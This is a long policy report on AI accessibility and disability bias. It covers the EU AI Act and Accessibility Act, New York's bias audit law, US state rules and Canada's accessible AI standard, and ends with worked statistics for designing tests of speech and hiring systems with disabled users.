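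Lawyers can read point (l) in two ways. *EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says it applies only where a high-risk system already falls within the scope of EU accessibility law. That would include a credit-scoring tool inside a consumer banking app, but not most hiring software, because the Accessibility Act covers consumer products and services. The other reading is that every high-risk system must meet the standards in the directives that point (l) cites. Recital 80 supports this reading, because it refers to "full and equal access for everyone potentially affected by or using AI technologies". Under the narrow reading, point (l) would also add little beyond the AI Act's own penalties. But the words "in accordance with" can support either side. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a cautious provider would make its interface accessible.

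Before sale, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring software, do this without an outside body. Under the procedure described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as documented.

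A provider of a biometric system can do the assessment itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications. Otherwise, an independent "notified body" must do it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III systems if self-assessment proves inadequate, but it has not done so.

The conformity assessment does not cover accessibility. The Act defines the assessment as demonstrating that the system meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), and the accessibility requirement, Article 16(l), is in Section 3. A provider could complete the assessment correctly even if its website did not work with screen readers, although it would still be breaking Article 16 if point (l) applied.

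### What the provider of a CV-screening system must do

Software that scores CVs and sends the top fifth to a manager is high-risk under the EU AI Act because it filters job applications. When a company selling such software lists the foreseeable risks, it will struggle to leave out disability, because the Act's Recital 57 names people with disabilities among those whom hiring systems may discriminate against. Researchers have also shown that GPT-4 ranked CVs lower when they mentioned a disability.

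The company then has to set its metrics, examine its data and run its tests. It has probably trained the model on past hiring decisions, and few of those records will include disability status. Article 10 requires it to identify gaps in its data that prevent compliance, so it should at least document this gap.

A developer can test hiring software for some disability bias without records of applicants' disabilities. It could run 1,000 CVs through the software, take the 200 that are shortlisted, and add a one-year gap to the work history in each. If only 140 of the altered CVs still scored high enough to be shortlisted, the software would have rejected 30% of the successful applicants because of the gap. This test would take a few hours.

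The company would need to keep dated and signed test reports in its technical documentation and declare the software's accuracy in the instructions. After the self-assessment, it would sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE marking (the EU's mark of compliance) and register the software in an EU database. It would not have to show the test reports to anyone before selling the software. The declaration and instructions would be public in the database, so a rejected applicant could look up the declared accuracy and any results for specific groups that the company had included.

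Nothing in Articles 9 to 15 requires human participants, so the company could comply without testing the software on disabled people. Selling the software without any test for disability bias would be much riskier. The company might argue that "as appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" leave the choice of groups to the provider, and that disabilities are too varied to test. A regulator could reply that the company had ignored a risk that legislators named and researchers had measured, when it could have checked part of it at little expense. The regulator would have the better argument, but no court can settle the question yet because the rules do not apply until 2027.

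Altered CVs would also miss some failures, because they show only how the software reacts to changes the tester thought of. Disabled applicants may have gone to a special school or worked part-time for years, and may have several such differences on the same CV. To find out how the software treats these applicants, the company would need real CVs from disabled people.

Regulators can ask for the technical documentation, and the Omnibus lets bodies that enforce equality law obtain it through those regulators. Unlike Workday's bias tests, this documentation would be hard to withhold as legal advice, because the AI Act requires the company to keep it. Employers will also have to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make the decision, so an applicant with an unusual CV would at least know that software had scored it.

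### Other rules in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban covers only systems that distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An AI companion that pushed people with intellectual disabilities to spend money they could not afford might break this rule, even if the developer did not intend it. But a speech recogniser that misunderstands a disabled caller isn't exploiting her, so the ban does little about systems that fail more often for disabled people.

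Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first using them. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the risks to them. A city that used the CV-screening software would therefore have to consider disabled applicants, but a private manufacturer using it would not have to do the assessment. The deployer can complete the assessment without running any tests, and the Omnibus lets it refer to parts of a data protection assessment it has already done.

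Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that people are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Paragraph 5 requires that notice to meet the applicable accessibility requirements. It applies only to the notice, so a chatbot with an accessible notice complies with paragraph 5 even if it misunderstands everything a user with aphasia types.

For systems that are not high-risk, Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct and suggests accessibility for disabled people as one topic. The Omnibus also allows providers of these systems to use sensitive personal data to look for bias, under strict conditions, but this provision "does not create any obligation" to look.

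### What the European Accessibility Act covers

The European Accessibility Act is a directive, which EU countries had to turn into national law. Its requirements have applied since 28 June 2025. It covers products such as computers, smartphones, cash machines, ticket machines and e-readers. It also covers services such as telephone and messaging, consumer banking, e-books, online shops and parts of passenger transport. Legislators wanted functional requirements precise enough to bind companies but flexible enough to allow innovation (*Directive (EU) 2019/882*, 2019).

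The requirements in Annex I mostly concern how people operate a product. For example, a product that communicates by sound must also offer another way to get the information. The annex adds functional performance criteria for features that its main requirements don't address. Under these criteria, a product that needs vocal input must have at least one way to operate it without speaking.

Under the European Accessibility Act, as under the American Section 508 standards, a bank's voice assistant could pass by offering a keypad, however badly it recognised slurred speech. The Act's requirement that services be "understandable" concerns whether customers can understand the service, so it does not cover a failure to recognise a customer's speech.

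Companies generally check their own compliance with the European Accessibility Act. According to the Luxembourg government, manufacturers must draw up technical documentation and a declaration of conformity and add the CE marking. If a product does not comply, they must correct it and tell the authorities. The Act does not require manufacturers to test products with disabled people. Service businesses with fewer than ten staff and small turnovers are exempt, and other companies can avoid a requirement that would impose a disproportionate burden or fundamentally alter the product.

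Most companies will test against EN 301 549, the European standard for accessible technology, which incorporates the WCAG criteria for websites and adds requirements for hardware, software and telephone calls. It also has a statement about people with "no or limited vocal capability", which is broader than the equivalent American criterion because it expressly includes people who can speak a little. But both call for a way to operate the product without speech.

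General chatbots are not on the Accessibility Act's list, and disability campaigners have pointed out that it does not address AI systems directly. It can still cover a chatbot in several situations:

- A chatbot in a banking app is part of a consumer banking service, and the bank remains responsible even if it bought the chatbot from another company.
- An assistant that comes with a phone's operating system is part of a covered product.
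- If a developer sells subscriptions to its chatbot online, the sign-up and payment steps are probably covered as e-commerce.

It is less clear whether the directive also covers the conversation after payment. It defines e-commerce as a service that customers use "with a view to concluding a consumer contract", and a paying customer who asks a chatbot for a recipe has already concluded one. The developer could also argue that a chatbot is not a messaging service, because EU telecoms law defines messaging as communication between people. On this reading, a blind customer could insist on an accessible payment page but not on an accessible chat window. A national regulator might well try to avoid such an odd result.

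### The delay and the missing standards

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, delayed them. They now apply to Annex III systems, including hiring software, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

If a provider starts selling a high-risk system before the new date, the rules do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. A company that launched its CV software in November 2027 could keep selling the same version in 2029 without the tests. Most software changes often, but the Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a model on newer CVs counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

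The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one on quality management systems. The others, including those on bias and data quality, were still in development.

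If the bias standard included disability among the characteristics to check, most providers would probably test for it, because following the standard is the easiest way to comply. If it only gave examples for sex and ethnic origin, providers could follow it and claim the presumption of conformity without testing for disability. A regulator could answer that the presumption covers only the requirements in the standard, but it would then have to prove what the law requires for disability without a standard.

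### Should the duties go further?

Both Acts draw on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU joined in 2011. Article 4 requires governments to act against disability discrimination by private companies and to promote research into goods and technologies that everyone can use. Article 9 requires them to promote accessible information technology at an early stage of design, when it costs least. The Convention places these duties on governments and the EU, so nobody can sue a developer for breaking them. Article 4 also requires governments to consult disabled people when making laws and policies that affect them, but this duty does not extend to product tests.

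The European Disability Forum's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) used the convention to criticise an early draft of the Act. The Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations across Europe, wrote the paper with Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups. That draft mentioned accessibility only in voluntary codes. The groups wanted accessibility to be mandatory for all AI systems "irrespective of perceived or actual level of risk". They argued that a smart home device might count as low-risk for most people but endanger someone who depends on it and cannot operate it.

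Legislators met part of this demand when they added point (l) to Article 16, but only for high-risk systems. The Forum's argument about risk is strong, because the AI Act classifies systems by their use, and the same failure can have very different consequences for different users. The Forum proposed applying the Accessibility Act's requirements to all AI, which would have improved interfaces but would not have required anyone to measure error rates. The paper listed some speech recognition systems among inaccessible technologies, but under the Accessibility Act, a keypad would be a sufficient alternative for most of them.

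The UN disability convention probably can't force the EU to go further. In *Z.* (2014), a case about leave for a mother who had a child through a surrogate, the EU's Court of Justice held that the convention's provisions were not precise enough for courts to use them to strike down EU legislation. But courts must interpret EU laws consistently with the convention as far as possible, which would help a claimant arguing that Article 16(l) covers every high-risk system.

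The case for narrower duties is mostly about the cost of compliance. In the Omnibus, legislators accepted that late standards and the late appointment of national regulators had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also noted that most EU companies are small, and allowed small and medium-sized firms, and some larger ones, to use simplified technical documentation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real", since the EU had only given itself more time.

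The cost argument justifies some delay for a small company that would otherwise have to guess which groups to test and how many errors are acceptable. It is weaker for a check like the one with altered CVs, which any company able to build the software could run without a standard. Testing a speech recogniser costs much more because the company has to recruit people with different speech impairments, and a small company may reasonably want to know how many it needs before it starts.

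## What do audit laws and Canada's AI accessibility standard add?

New York City requires an independent audit of hiring software before an employer uses it, but the audit compares results only by sex, race and ethnicity. Several American states have rules on automated decisions that protect disabled people, but none of these rules requires an audit. Canada published a national standard in December 2025 that calls for testing before use and separate results for disabled people, but it is voluntary.

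### How a New York bias audit works

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will let most developers of hiring software assess their own products.

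The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how to calculate the impact ratio. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the software puts forward, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software puts forward 100 men and 60 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. If the software had put forward only 54 women, their rate would be 36% and their ratio 0.72.

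Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of disparate impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. The department also explains that the employer is responsible for the audit, not the vendor, though a vendor may arrange one for its customers.

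### Why the audit would miss disabled applicants

The city's rules require ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) found that industry lobbying helped keep other characteristics, including disability, out of the rules.

Adding disability to the list would not be enough, because an auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. The ADA stops employers from asking about disability before a job offer, and the city doesn't let auditors guess missing characteristics. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. About 1% of people stutter, so audits would often exclude them.

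The method for software that gives scores causes another problem. The auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of a selection rate. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 50 of them stutter, and managers interview the top 100. If 25 of the 50 score above the median, their impact ratio is 1.0, a perfect result, even if none of them reached the top 100.

The rules also exclude tools that only transcribe an interview, so a speech recogniser that mistranscribes a candidate's answers needs no audit of its own, although software that scores the transcript might.

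Test data could allow audits to cover disability. An auditor may use it when an employer has too little data from real applicants, and it could come from volunteers with different impairments. But the city sets no standards for it.

For now, disabled applicants benefit mainly from the notice, which must state which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request a reasonable accommodation. An applicant with slurred speech would at least learn that software was scoring her.

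### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices were from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York.

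These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer may have no such software, may have sent its notices by email, or may have decided that the law does not apply. The rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law.

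Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to do this. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad result on a public website could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

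*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the researchers could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. It found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, a worse result than the earlier count. The two findings are compatible because a single audit contains many ratios and needs only one low ratio to be included in the 53%. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

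Two of the study's six authors work for the ACLU, which has filed complaints against vendors of hiring tests, but they published their data and code so that others can check the findings. They also documented several reasons to distrust the audits themselves:

- In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If the missing applicants all belonged to a single group, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that they resembled the applicants whose details were known, the figure was 28%.
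- Some auditors who used test data had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit says nothing about the software.
- Several employers' reports contained identical figures. The law lets employers pool their data, so a reader often cannot tell how much of it came from the employer in question.
- Of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year.

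### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right department.

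Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer. They write for a consultancy that sells the audits the law requires and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings matches DLA Piper's.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave the city no power to investigate in this way, but the Comptroller concluded that the city could search for violations and rarely did.

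### State laws that cover disability

The state rules reach disabled people because they build on civil rights or consumer protection law and not on a list of ratios.

| State | In force | What deployers must do | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, employment regulations | 1 October 2025 | Avoid discriminating through automated systems; keep records for four years | The same, if they act as an employer's agent |
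| New Jersey, disparate impact rules | December 2025 | Avoid unequal effects or justify them | No separate duty |
| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | 1 January 2026 | Avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect at work; tell applicants and staff about its use | No separate duty |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Disclose automated decisions; correct wrong data; offer human review | Meet documentation duties |

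California's regulations cover testing in the most detail. They make anti-bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case, and a court may consider the tests' quality, recency, scope and results, and how the employer responded. The regulations don't require testing, but a lack of it is also relevant, so an opponent can use it against the employer. A vendor such as Workday, which applicants are already suing under the same California statute, would have to disclose its tests to get credit for them, and would lose the legal privilege that now protects them.

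The regulations also warn that software measuring reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against people with certain disabilities. An employer that tested such software only for race and sex discrimination would have trouble arguing that its tests covered this risk.

Illinois law prohibits discriminatory results, much like the ADA, and mainly adds a requirement to notify applicants. New Jersey's law reaches further because it also covers housing, lending and businesses open to the public. The state's civil rights agency said in January 2025 guidance that organisations can be liable for discrimination by a tool that another company built. A New Jersey clinic with a telephone system like Emma could therefore have to justify failing callers with slurred speech, but neither state requires organisations to measure such failures first.

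### Colorado's retreat

Colorado came closest to requiring developers and deployers to look for disability bias in advance. Its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have required both to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including disability discrimination, and would have required deployers to complete impact assessments.

On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a law replacing the Colorado AI Act. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it also drops the impact assessments. The remaining provisions apply when automated technology materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone.

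According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, people can ask for a meaningful human review after an adverse decision and have factually incorrect personal data corrected. An applicant whose interview transcript attributes to her words she never said could probably use both rights. But she would have to notice the problem and act on it herself, and her review would not show how often the software fails other people with the same impairment.

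Enforcement may also be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber complained that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve more months. The promise is a problem for disabled people because a system's higher failure rate for them is almost never intentional when nobody has looked for it.

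The start date of 1 January 2027 is fairly firm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November. California's rules on automated decisions under its privacy law start the same day, but they are separate from the state's employment regulations.

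### Federal bills

Two bills in Congress would require assessments nationwide, and both mention disability. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have the Federal Trade Commission require large companies, and smaller ones that build systems for them, to assess automated systems used for important decisions such as hiring, lending and health care. Companies would have to check whether a system performs differently for people with different characteristics, including disability, and send the Commission summaries of their assessments.

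The AI Civil Rights Act would require developers and deployers to evaluate such systems before use, and to bring in an independent auditor if harm is plausible. Unlike Local Law 144, it would also prohibit the discrimination that an audit might reveal.

Earlier versions of both bills lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2025. Their sponsors introduced new versions later that year, and these will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

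### What Canada's standard asks for

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025) is the most demanding document of its kind. Jutta Treviranus, who described the simulated vehicle driving into her friend's wheelchair, chaired the committee that wrote it. The agency requires at least 30% of each committee's experts to be disabled people.

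The standard uses the Accessible Canada Act's definition of disability, which, unlike Britain's, includes temporary impairments, such as slurred speech that clears up a few months after a stroke.

A Canadian bank that chose to follow the standard when buying a voice assistant for its telephone line would have to seek to involve disabled people at every stage, from first considering the assistant to monitoring it in use (clause 11.4.1). Before launch, it would have to pay disabled people or their organisations to test the assistant's accessibility and carry out an impact assessment (clause 12.6.3). Neutral experts would also have to verify that the assistant meets the accessibility and equity criteria before the bank finalises the purchase (clause 12.6.4).

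A developer that follows the standard has duties too. Clause 12.5.2 requires it to engage and pay disabled people to test accessibility before anyone uses the system. That clause refers to the standard's requirements for accessible interfaces, most of which come from EN 301 549, the European standard. Clauses 11.1.2 and 11.1.3 cover model performance, and require organisations to make a system perform "comparably" for disabled people and to report separate results for them. Neither clause requires the results to come from tests with disabled participants, so a developer could use existing recordings of dysarthric speech.

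The standard uses the term "statistical discrimination" for the harm that statistical reasoning does to people who are far from the average, and states that proportional representation in the data does not eliminate it. Clause 11.2.1 therefore forbids basing a risk assessment only on the majority. Clause 11.2.6 requires informed consent and an equivalent alternative before an organisation uses AI to help make decisions about disabled people. Where harm could be serious or irreversible, clause 11.2.2 does not allow an organisation to delay protective measures because it lacks precise figures. This matters for rare impairments, where a company might otherwise argue that it had too few test users to be sure of a problem.

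The standard leaves the acceptable number of failures to negotiation. Clause 12.8.3 requires organisations to work with national disability organisations and experts to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. The bank might agree, for example, that the assistant must complete nine in ten calls from people with moderate dysarthria. If performance later fell below the agreed criteria, clause 12.13.3 would require the bank to stop using the assistant until it had fixed the problem.

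Clause 12.11 covers callers whom the assistant still cannot understand. The bank must let them choose a decision by a person with relevant expertise, or have such a person supervise the AI. The alternative must be comparable in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience, so a human line open only one morning a week would not qualify. Clause 11.4.3 offers a similar choice to all clients and employees, so nobody would have to disclose a disability to get it.

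### How the standard could become binding

The standard uses "shall" throughout, but it binds only organisations that choose to comply. Accessibility Standards Canada describes its standards as voluntary and says it can recommend them to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act. The 2019 Act lets the federal cabinet turn accessibility standards into regulations. A federal commissioner could then enforce most of those regulations with fines.

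Regulations under the Act would bind federal departments and federally regulated businesses such as banks, airlines and telephone companies, but not most Canadian hospitals, shops and employers, which the provinces regulate. The regulations would affect foreign developers through their contracts, since a bank could not buy a voice assistant without evidence that it met the standard.

The government would probably have to make the text more precise first. The standard doesn't define "comparably", and according to its introduction, the committee preferred processes and outcomes to exact technical rules because disabled people and AI systems vary so much. More detailed guidance is due to follow. Clause 12.3 would also be costly as written, because it requires organisations to announce their intention to use any AI system, whether or not it affects disabled people directly. A bank might have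 to give public notice of its spam filter.

### Do audits turn into paperwork?

The main objection to mandatory audits is that companies will buy a report, post it where nobody looks and leave the software unchanged. There is plenty of evidence for this from New York. Trained students often could not find the reports in half an hour, some audits used random numbers, and the law let employers keep using the software whatever the results were. The researchers could not tell whether the law had reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

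Supporters of audits can answer that New York designed its law badly and then barely enforced it. Most of the evidence fits this explanation. The law lets employers decide whether it covers them, sets no standard for test data, places no duty on the vendor that could fix the software, and creates no central register of audits. The misrouted calls and the 17 potential violations were enforcement failures that the city could have avoided under the existing law. More than half of the audits revealed at least one ratio that needed an explanation, so auditing did not simply hide problems.

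Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws cover disability and that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool. Registration would make it much harder to hide bad results. But having to file results would give employers an even stronger reason to choose favourable data or a lenient auditor, so the law would also have to control how auditors run the test. And registration would not end null compliance if employers could still decide that their software was exempt.

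New York's experience is evidence only that a weak audit law produces weak audits, and no American jurisdiction has yet tried a strict one. Canada's standard is at some risk of producing weak assessments too, because it requires many plans, notices and assessments without defining a good result. Its right to an alternative depends less on how well those documents are done, because a caller whom the bank's assistant could not understand would reach a person even if the impact assessment had missed the problem.

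## How could a test on disabled users be designed so that a regulator could check it?

A regulator can check a test if the developer fixes the method in advance and records enough detail for someone else to repeat it. If a speech system fails 5% of callers in general and 15% of callers with slurred speech, a test needs about 140 people in each group to detect the gap reliably. Many groups of disabled people are too small or too varied for such a comparison, so a developer also needs methods that work with a handful of people.

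Suppose the developer of a telephone booking line like Emma wants to show that the line performs "comparably" for disabled callers under Canada's standard. The developer has to decide whom to test, on which tasks, what counts as a failure, whom to compare them with, and how large a gap is unacceptable. It should record these decisions, with a date, before it sees any results. Otherwise it could try several methods and report only the most flattering result, and a regulator would have no way to tell.

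### Which people and which tasks

For a telephone line, the useful groups are defined by how people speak: those who slur their speech, stutter, pause for a long time, or talk through a speech device. The developer also needs to recruit people at every level of severity, because volunteers tend to be mildly affected. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) describes recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project that speech-language pathologists rated on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of how easy the speaker was to understand cluster heavily at the mildest level. A system's average score on such recordings mostly reflects people whose speech it already recognizes.

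Recruitment can exclude the disabled users most likely to have trouble with a system. Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, a notice for stroke survivors, asks for adults who can follow basic instructions, read or repeat simple sentences, and get online. These conditions are sensible for making recordings, but they exclude some of the callers who would struggle most with a booking line. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that separate results for each group may be invalid if the selection of people in the data was biased and the tester makes no explicit assumptions about how. The developer should therefore report who could not take part and why.

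The test should use tasks people ring a surgery for, such as booking or cancelling an appointment, describing an urgent symptom and asking to speak to a person. Testers should do some tasks in their own words, as real callers do, although reading set sentences aloud makes scoring easier. They should also do some on their own phones, including on speakerphone.

### What counts as a failure, and compared with whom

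Because word error rate treats every wrong word alike, Alsayegh and Masood added two measures of whether a transcript keeps the speaker's meaning, and Zheng and colleagues scored their competition on meaning as well as on words. But none of these measures shows whether a caller who wanted an appointment got one. The main measure should be the share of callers who complete the task within a set number of attempts, counting anyone who hangs up as a failure. Word error rate is still useful for finding out what went wrong.

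*It's Complicated* (2026) makes a similar point about communication aids, the devices and apps that people use when they cannot rely on speech. Researchers often judge the software by speed, so a device would score well if it finished sentences quickly, even in words its user would never choose.

The comparison group should do the same tasks under the same conditions and be of similar age, since people who have Parkinson's disease or have had a stroke are usually older than the average caller. For some systems, a fair comparison is not enough. If hospitals used to give disabled patients too little rehabilitation, a model trained on hospital records to predict how much patients will receive could be equally accurate for everyone and still repeat the old pattern.

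### How many people a test needs

Two figures determine the size of the test. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when no gap exists. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist. If p₁ is the failure rate for general users and p₂ the rate for the disabled group, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

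The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For failure rates of 5% and 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01, or about 138 people. The table shows how quickly the number falls as the failure gets worse.

| Failure rate, general users | Failure rate, disabled group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
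| 5% | 30% | 33 |
| 5% | 50% | 12 |

The formula is rough for small groups, and an exact calculation for the bottom row gives a figure closer to 20. Even so, a developer needs very few testers to discover that its system fails half of all callers with severe dysarthria, so the cost of a large trial can excuse missing a small gap but not one that large.

If each tester makes several recordings, the developer cannot simply count recordings, because a system that misunderstands someone once will probably misunderstand them again. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one recording says nothing about the speaker's next and 1 if all of a speaker's recordings succeed or fail together. With m recordings per speaker,

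effective number = total recordings ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ, the correlation between results from the same speaker, is 0.5, then 600 recordings from 30 speakers provide as much evidence as 600 ÷ 10.5, or about 57, independent recordings. If each speaker gave five recordings instead of 20, the 150 recordings would still be equivalent to 50 independent ones. Extra recordings from the same people add little, so the developer should recruit more people and collect fewer recordings from each. At this correlation, 83 speakers giving five recordings each would provide about as much evidence as 138 people giving one. The developer has to estimate ρ from its own results, and a regulator should ask for that estimate and the number of speakers.

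### What gap is too large

It would be better for a regulator to make the developer show that each group's failure rate is below a limit than to forbid only statistically significant gaps between groups. If only significant gaps were forbidden, a developer could pass by testing very few people. With ten people in each group, a test would detect the difference between failure rates of 5% and 15% less than one time in twenty.

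If a system fails none of n testers, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures one time in twenty. After 30 calls by 30 different testers without a failure, the true rate could be nearly 10%. To show that it is below 5%, the developer would need about 60 testers and no failures.

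The right limit on failures depends on what happens to the callers the system fails. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable if those callers reach a person within a minute, but not if they are reporting chest pain and have no way to reach one. Canada's standard is probably right to leave such limits to negotiation with disability organisations, since statistics on how often a system fails cannot determine how much failure people should have to accept.

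### Why a ratio of selection rates misleads

The four-fifths rule, which flags an impact ratio below 0.8, works badly with small numbers. Suppose software shortlists 50 of 100 non-disabled applicants, and ten disabled people also apply. The ratio is 1.0 if it shortlists five of the ten, 0.8 if it shortlists four and 0.6 if it shortlists three, so one person changes the ratio by 0.2. If the software gave every applicant the same 50% chance, it would still shortlist three or fewer of the ten about 17% of the time and be flagged. If it halved disabled applicants' chances to 25%, it would shortlist four or more of them about 22% of the time and pass.

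In a real but extreme case calculated by the City of Urbana, Illinois (2014), seventeen men and one woman applied for a job as an arborist, and five of the men went through. The selection rate for women was zero, which counts as adverse impact, but a random draw of five names would have left her out 72% of the time.

Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), large differences may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the differences are not statistically significant. But when most applicants fail, a significance test can miss discrimination against a small group. If an employer rejects 90% of all applicants, it could reject all 28 disabled applicants without reaching the usual 5% significance threshold, because the probability of that happening by chance is 0.9²⁸, or about 5.2%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) sets out how to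 calculate when a group is too small for any result to be conclusive.

The ratio can also hide a failure in a large group. If a speech system fails 5% of general users and 15% of disabled users, its success rates are 95% and 85%. The ratio of those rates is 0.89, which is above four-fifths, even though the system fails disabled users three times as often.

### Why group measures fit disability poorly

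In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Trewin, then an accessibility researcher at IBM, gave three reasons why group fairness is a poor measure for disability. In Trewin's example, 50 of 1,000 job applicants are disabled and AI chooses 20 to interview, so group fairness would require about one disabled person among the 20. First, the employer often doesn't know who is disabled, because applicants have good reason not to disclose it. Second, a result for all disabled people can hide discrimination against some of them, and there are too many possible subgroups to test each one. Third, the measure cannot allow for genuine differences between groups.

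In Trewin's example, five of the 50 use assistive technology such as a screen reader, which makes the online test slow to use. If the software treats slowness as lack of skill, it will reject all five every time. Nobody could detect this from the results, because with only 20 places for 1,000 people, a random draw would also leave out all five about 90% of the time.

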